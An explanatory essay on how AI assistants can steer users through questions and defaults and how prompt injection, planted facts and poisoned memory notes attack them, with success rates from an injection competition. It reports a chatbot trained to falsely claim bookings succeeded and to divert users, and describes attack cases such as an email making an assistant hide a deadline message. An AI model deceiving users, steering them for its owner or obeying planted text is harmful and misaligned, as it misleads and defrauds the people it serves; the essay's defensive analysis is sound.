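Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It covers a system's effect as well as its purpose, so it can apply even if the model learned to target such people by accident.

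Gullibility isn't on that list. A separate ban on purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques could cover a chatbot that encouraged gullible users to take drugs, but it also applies only when the technique causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Steering someone towards a different ebook would hardly meet that condition, and steering them towards an overpriced flight probably wouldn't either. Most commercial steering is therefore left to ordinary consumer law.

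### How a question can steer

An assistant can manipulate the user even by asking a question, because whoever writes the question decides which options the user chooses between. Suppose the studio owner says "Get the brochure printed", and her assistant asks, "Standard or premium paper from Printwell?" She may answer "standard" without noticing that she has also agreed to a printer she never chose.

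The order of the options can also influence her, as it influenced clicks on Bing's questions. In the book experiment, though, listing sponsored books first had only a modest effect. Order might matter more to a hurried owner choosing between two names than to a reader comparing books.

Defaults may influence the user more strongly. Many more employees join a pension scheme when their employer enrols them automatically, even though they can leave. An assistant that says "I'll use Printwell unless you stop me in ten minutes" also sets a default, and a user who is in a meeting agrees by saying nothing. Stating an assumption this way is useful when the assistant is trying to guess what the user wants, but it can also be a way to sell them something.

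An assistant's decision to ask a question can itself steer the user. Wu and colleagues found that when a user asked to buy a ticket from a particular airline, GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative about nine times in ten. They also note that US regulators have condemned websites that keep prompting people and let them choose only "accept" or "remind me later". Such prompts use the burden of answering to get people to agree.

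Williams and colleagues found that training can teach a chatbot to steer users with questions. In another of their settings, a booking tool kept failing, and the simulated users gave bad ratings when the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage people with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to divert users from booking. A reviewer can easily spot a false claim but may miss this kind of steering, because a question about the weather looks considerate.

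The value-of-information rule helps to expose questions that serve the assistant's owner rather than the user, provided that the utilities are the user's. A traveller who has named an airline gains nothing from hearing about an equivalent flight that costs more, so the assistant has no reason to interrupt. But if the assistant counts its owner's commission as a benefit, it will conclude from the same calculation that it should ask.

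### When an outsider writes the context

A seller who can't pay the assistant's owner may try to influence the assistant directly through the text on a product page. This is one use of prompt injection, in which an outsider adds text to material the assistant will read, intending the assistant to treat it as an instruction.

The attack is possible because a language model receives everything as text. The studio owner's request and Sam Lee's email arrive in one long sequence, and although the software can mark where each part came from, the model has to learn to treat them differently. A secretary who opens a letter that reads "Pay the bearer $500" knows that it is evidence of what its writer wants, not of what her employer wants. The same applies to text on a web page or in a shared file, which is why such text has no authority by default under OpenAI's rules.

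Refusing to obey planted instructions doesn't protect an assistant from planted facts. An email that appears to come from Sam Lee might say that he has a new bank account, without telling anyone to do anything. Suppose that each year one client in 200 changes banks, and fraudsters impersonate another one in 200 and send the same message. The email is then as likely to be false as true, however convincing it looks. An assistant that infers a lot from context is especially exposed to this attack, because an outsider can put false evidence in every source it relies on.

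Stored memories make the problem last longer. If the assistant saves the new account number as a note, it may use the note months later with no sign that the number came from an email. A planted note could even record a false permission, such as "The owner lets me pay invoices under $500 without asking." An assistant that treats its notes as a record of what the owner said would be following an outsider's rule.

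Copilot stores more facts when a pasted document contains "remember this", which shows how a document could plant a note granting new permissions in an assistant's memory. An assistant could limit the damage by saving the source of each note and accepting new permissions only from the user's own messages.

### How often attacks succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker had to write a marketing email that made the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the assistant took the harmful action and its final message gave no hint of it.

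Attacks succeeded against every model tested, from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly harder to attack, if at all.

Attackers in the competition could see the conversation and knew which action they had to cause, so an ordinary attacker would probably succeed less often per attempt. But an attacker can send many emails. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. If each had an 8.5% chance, 20 attempts would give an 83% chance.

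The competition wasn't fully independent of the companies whose models it tested. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were among the authors, along with staff from British and American government institutes. The models date from 2025, and newer models may resist attacks better or worse.

### When asking the user helps

The studio owner can often catch a false claim that the assistant can't. If the assistant tells her, "An email from Sam Lee's address gives a new bank account. Can you confirm it with him?", she can call the number she has always used. The question helps because it prompts her to look outside the inbox for evidence the attacker doesn't control.

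"Allow this payment to Sam Lee?" is much less useful. She expects to pay him, so she would probably approve the payment whether or not the account was his, and the assistant would learn little from her answer.

Suppose one payment in 100 would go to a fraudster and cost the studio $5,000, an expected loss of $50 per payment. If the owner stops 14% of the fraudulent payments, roughly the rate at which testers stopped a dangerous command in Claude Code, each prompt saves $7 on average. If she calls the client and stops 95%, each prompt saves $47.50, which would justify a much longer interruption.

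Even a user who reads carefully can't judge some actions. She can't be expected to know whether a script will copy her files to a stranger, or which of 300 emails the assistant is about to mark as read contains a deadline. A log of the assistant's actions might reveal the problem, but Dziemian and colleagues note that such logs are too long and complex for people to check effectively. Asking for her approval in these cases makes her responsible for a risk she can't see. The developer should block the action, limit it to something she can undo, or have separate software check it.

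A compromised assistant may also write a misleading question. If an attacker has tricked it into sending the contract to a false address, it might ask only, "Ready to send the contract to Sam?" Ordinary software outside the model should therefore fill in the details of an approval prompt, and could mark any address the studio has never used.

Often the assistant doesn't need to ask. Suppose a user asks it to find a printer, and a web page it reads contains an instruction to send her contact list somewhere. Nothing in her request calls for that, so the assistant can ignore the instruction, finish the search and tell her what it found on the page.
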